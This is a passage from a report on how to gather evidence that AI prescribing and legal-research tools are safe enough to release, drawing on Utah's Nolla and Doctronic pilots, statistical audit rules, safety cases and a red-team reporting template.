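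A newer Utah pilot lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions monthly.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes what Nolla must achieve to advance. Physicians must agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions, and the app must catch every hard stop, meaning a patient it should refer to a physician because the drug isn't suitable.

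Requiring the app to miss no hard stops provides strong evidence only if enough patients need one. If only five of the first 100 patients need a hard stop and the app catches all five, the upper bound on its miss rate is 45%. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to bring the bound below 5%. Utah could get the missing evidence by having testers pose as patients who need a hard stop.

The agreement threshold also needs a precise definition. Fierce Healthcare reports that in Doctronic's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctronic would meet a 95% rule like Nolla's only on the second figure.

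The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody gave a second opinion on renewals that the first physician had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

Before the prescription-renewal pilot, Doctronic presented evidence from a different task. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a company study in which the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a compatible treatment plan in 99%. A system that renews prescriptions mainly has to identify when a patient should no longer take a drug, which that study didn't measure.

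A staged release also needs a rule for stopping. Suppose the hospital expects moderate errors in 0.5% of replies, audits 1,000 replies a month, and pauses the assistant if it finds ten or more such errors. The table shows the chance of a pause in a given month.

| True rate of moderate errors | Expected in 1,000 replies | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 54% |
| 1.5% | 15 | 93% |

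This rule would probably catch a tripled error rate within a month but might take two or three months to catch a doubled one. Severe errors are too rare for a count of ten, so the hospital could pause after a single case. Small spot checks also miss many errors. If an app issues ten harmful prescriptions in a month and physicians check a random 10% of all prescriptions, they have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the harmful ones (0.9¹⁰).

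The hospital also has to be able to stop using the assistant. If it has reassigned the staff who used to answer messages, pausing the assistant would leave patients with no replies, so managers would be reluctant to do it.

### Retesting after a change

Zhao counts the model, its instructions, the document search, the filters, and the text generation settings as parts of the tested version. Changing any of these can make earlier results out of date. After a small change, the hospital might rerun its fixed set and test a short sample of recent messages. After switching to a new model, it should repeat the acceptance test and check whether clinicians still catch the errors, since the new model's mistakes may be less obvious.

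Some changes affect the evidence even when the assistant stays the same. If patients start asking about a new drug, the hospital needs new test messages. If the testers switch to a different scorer, they should use it to rescore some old answers, because otherwise the failure rate can appear to change when the assistant hasn't. The hospital's contract with the supplier should require notice of updates and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

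### The safety case

A safety case puts the argument and its evidence in one document. Dong and colleagues describe it as a justification that a system is safe for a given application in a defined operating environment. They note that the UK requires one for nuclear energy. A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

For the hospital assistant, the main claim might be that this version is acceptably safe for drafting replies to adults about scans and regular medicines, with a clinician approving each reply. Four smaller claims would support it:

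- The hospital has identified the failures that matter.
- Severe errors in drafts are rarer than the agreed limit.
- Clinicians catch the agreed share of them.
- The hospital will notice if either rate worsens, and can stop.

Adversarial results contribute most to the first claim, because they reveal failures that people might not think of in a planning meeting. They can also disprove the second or third claim, and a plausible prompt that repeatedly produces a severe error on an everyday subject may be enough. An adversarial test that finds no failures can't establish the second claim, which requires testing on representative messages.

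Each step also depends on assumptions that the author has to defend, which Dong and colleagues call side-claims. One example is the assumption that next year's messages will resemble last year's. A maker who wants to sell a product may skip the weak ones, so the hospital should ask a reviewer from outside the company to look for red-team findings that the safety case doesn't address.

Kaur suggests that researchers could calculate the most that each kind of evidence can change the odds that a system is unsafe. A safety case would then be unsound if it claimed more confidence than all its evidence together could provide. Kaur hasn't developed this idea formally and isn't sure it would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

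### A short reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-item template for reporting a red-team test that finds no failures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure for which the developer gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and tests. The shorter template below also covers tests that find some failures, and adds Zhao's requirements to identify the version and the scorer. The example is invented.

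| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure counted | Draft confirms a dose that the record doesn't support |
| Version tested | Model, instructions, records search and filters, with dates |
| Source of the prompts | Two pharmacists wrote a fixed list |
| What counts as one test | One patient's situation |
| Tests and failures | 300 tests, 2 failures |
| Wordings and responses per test | One of each |
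| Scorer | A third pharmacist read every draft |
| 95% upper bound | 2.1% |
| Limit set in advance | 3% |
| Red team's record on models known to be unsafe or acceptable | Not applicable to a fixed list |
| Claim supported | The assistant wrongly confirms a dose in at most 2.1% of replies to messages like these |
| Not covered | Patients who argue back, and all other kinds of message |

A hospital could ask for one such table for each serious failure. The maker should already have most of the information.

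### The two products

The next table applies the procedure to the hospital assistant. The figures under "Sufficient result" are illustrations, not recommended limits.

| Claim | Evidence | Sufficient result | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts rarely contain severe errors | Clinicians check drafts for 30,000 randomly chosen messages, which patients never see | No severe errors, so at most about 1 in 10,000 | Next year's messages may differ |
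| The assistant meets its specification | 300 new situations for each condition | No severe errors, so at most about 1% for each | People who keep rewording a request |
| Clinicians catch severe errors | 200 planted errors in a practice queue | 188 caught, so a catch rate of at least about 90% | Busy days, and errors unlike the planted ones |
| Patients are no worse off | A pilot that assigns patients to the assistant or the present service and follows up all of them | Harm no more common than now, within a margin set in advance | Harm that is too rare or slow to appear in the pilot |

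Checking 30,000 drafts is a lot of work, but a hospital that receives a million messages a year gets that many in about 11 days. Clinicians could write their own replies as usual and compare the assistant's drafts with them.

The legal research tool needs separate evidence for lawyers and tenants. The results are again invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Sufficient result | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
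| Cited cases exist and support the answer | A lawyer reads every case cited in answers to 300 questions from the firm's own work | No faulty citations, so at most about 1% of answers have one | Areas of law that the firm rarely handles |
| Hidden instructions don't change the research | A red team that breaks most tools with a planted weakness and few sound ones | The team fails in two separate campaigns | An opponent with more time |
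| Lawyers notice misdescribed cases | 100 planted errors in practice research | 90 caught, so a catch rate of at least about 84% | Work done close to a deadline |
| Tenants take a sound next step | Volunteers with invented disputes use the tool or their usual sources | More tool users choose soundly, and no more of them abandon a valid defence | Real tenants under pressure |

Adversarial prompts supply the main evidence for only two of these eight claims, the ones about the assistant's specification and hidden instructions. A firm could reasonably give the tool to its lawyers without evidence about tenants, but a company that sells it to tenants would need that evidence.

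### Three positions on sufficient evidence

People who agree on this procedure can still disagree about how much of it must be done before release. Some would require trials with real users first. Kaur compares this with medicine, where regulators once took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After failures such as thalidomide, they began to require trials large enough to support the claims based on them. The study by Bean and colleagues is another reason for caution, because using a model didn't help the volunteers identify conditions.

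Critics reply that a newer model has usually replaced the tested one by the time a trial's results appear. A trial with 10,000 patients would also probably miss a harm that affects one in 100,000. Supporters can answer that a trial tests how clinicians use the model as well as the model itself. If clinicians approve drafts without reading them, a newer model won't fix that. A trial can also detect common harms, which are worth ruling out even if rare ones remain.

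Others would compare the tool with what people have now, which may be no doctor or lawyer at all. Utah officials made this argument for Doctronic, according to Fortune (2026), saying it could cut costs, prevent gaps in medication and relieve overworked rural clinicians. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. Delaying a tool also harms people, though nobody records that harm as the result of not having it.

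The comparison depends on accurate information about the current situation. Doctronic's co-founder says that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. He has a financial interest in the system, and the figures don't show how many deaths it would prevent. About three months into the pilot, the Utah office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

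People who have a doctor may also switch to a cheaper tool. HealthDay reports that Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, excluding medicines, while a dermatologist's visit costs $150 to $300. For a patient who would otherwise have paid for the visit, the right comparison for the app is a dermatologist.

An average improvement can also hide new harm. Suppose that, of 1,000 tenants with a valid defence against eviction, 300 would find the defence without the tool and 460 with it. If the 460 include only 260 of the original 300, the tool has helped 200 tenants and misled 40 who would have found their defence without it. Someone who compares only the totals would release the tool, but someone who thinks its maker owes something to the 40 might first require a warning, a second check or a route to a human adviser.

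The third position is to release narrowly and learn from monitoring. Its supporters argue that no laboratory test can reproduce the messages real patients will send, and that a limited, supervised release is the quickest way to collect them. In its prescription-renewal pilot, Utah restricted Doctronic to about 190 drugs and excluded injectables and controlled drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

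Utah's Medical Licensing Board disagreed. In an April 2026 letter, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the programme only after it was running. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot, and the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the state's finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". The state later dropped two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board.

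The main objection to this position is that monitoring detects only the harm somebody looks for or reports. The Utah office said neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about three months, but patients may not connect a later illness with a renewal that should have been refused. A pilot can reduce this problem by following up every patient, as the randomised trial in Kenya did.

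Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could find out. These include how well people manage without the tool and how many of its users would otherwise have seen a professional. Researchers could also study whether monitoring would detect harm before it affected many people, whether those harmed could recover, and how much a trial of one model reveals about the next.

The decision can differ between products. For a tool that advises on acne creams, a narrow release with monitoring seems reasonable, because the creams mostly cause redness, dryness or peeling, which patients notice and can treat by stopping the cream. If a legal tool leads a tenant to believe wrongly that she has no defence against eviction, she may lose her home without anyone learning that the tool was at fault. The maker of that tool should at least complete the study with volunteers before release.
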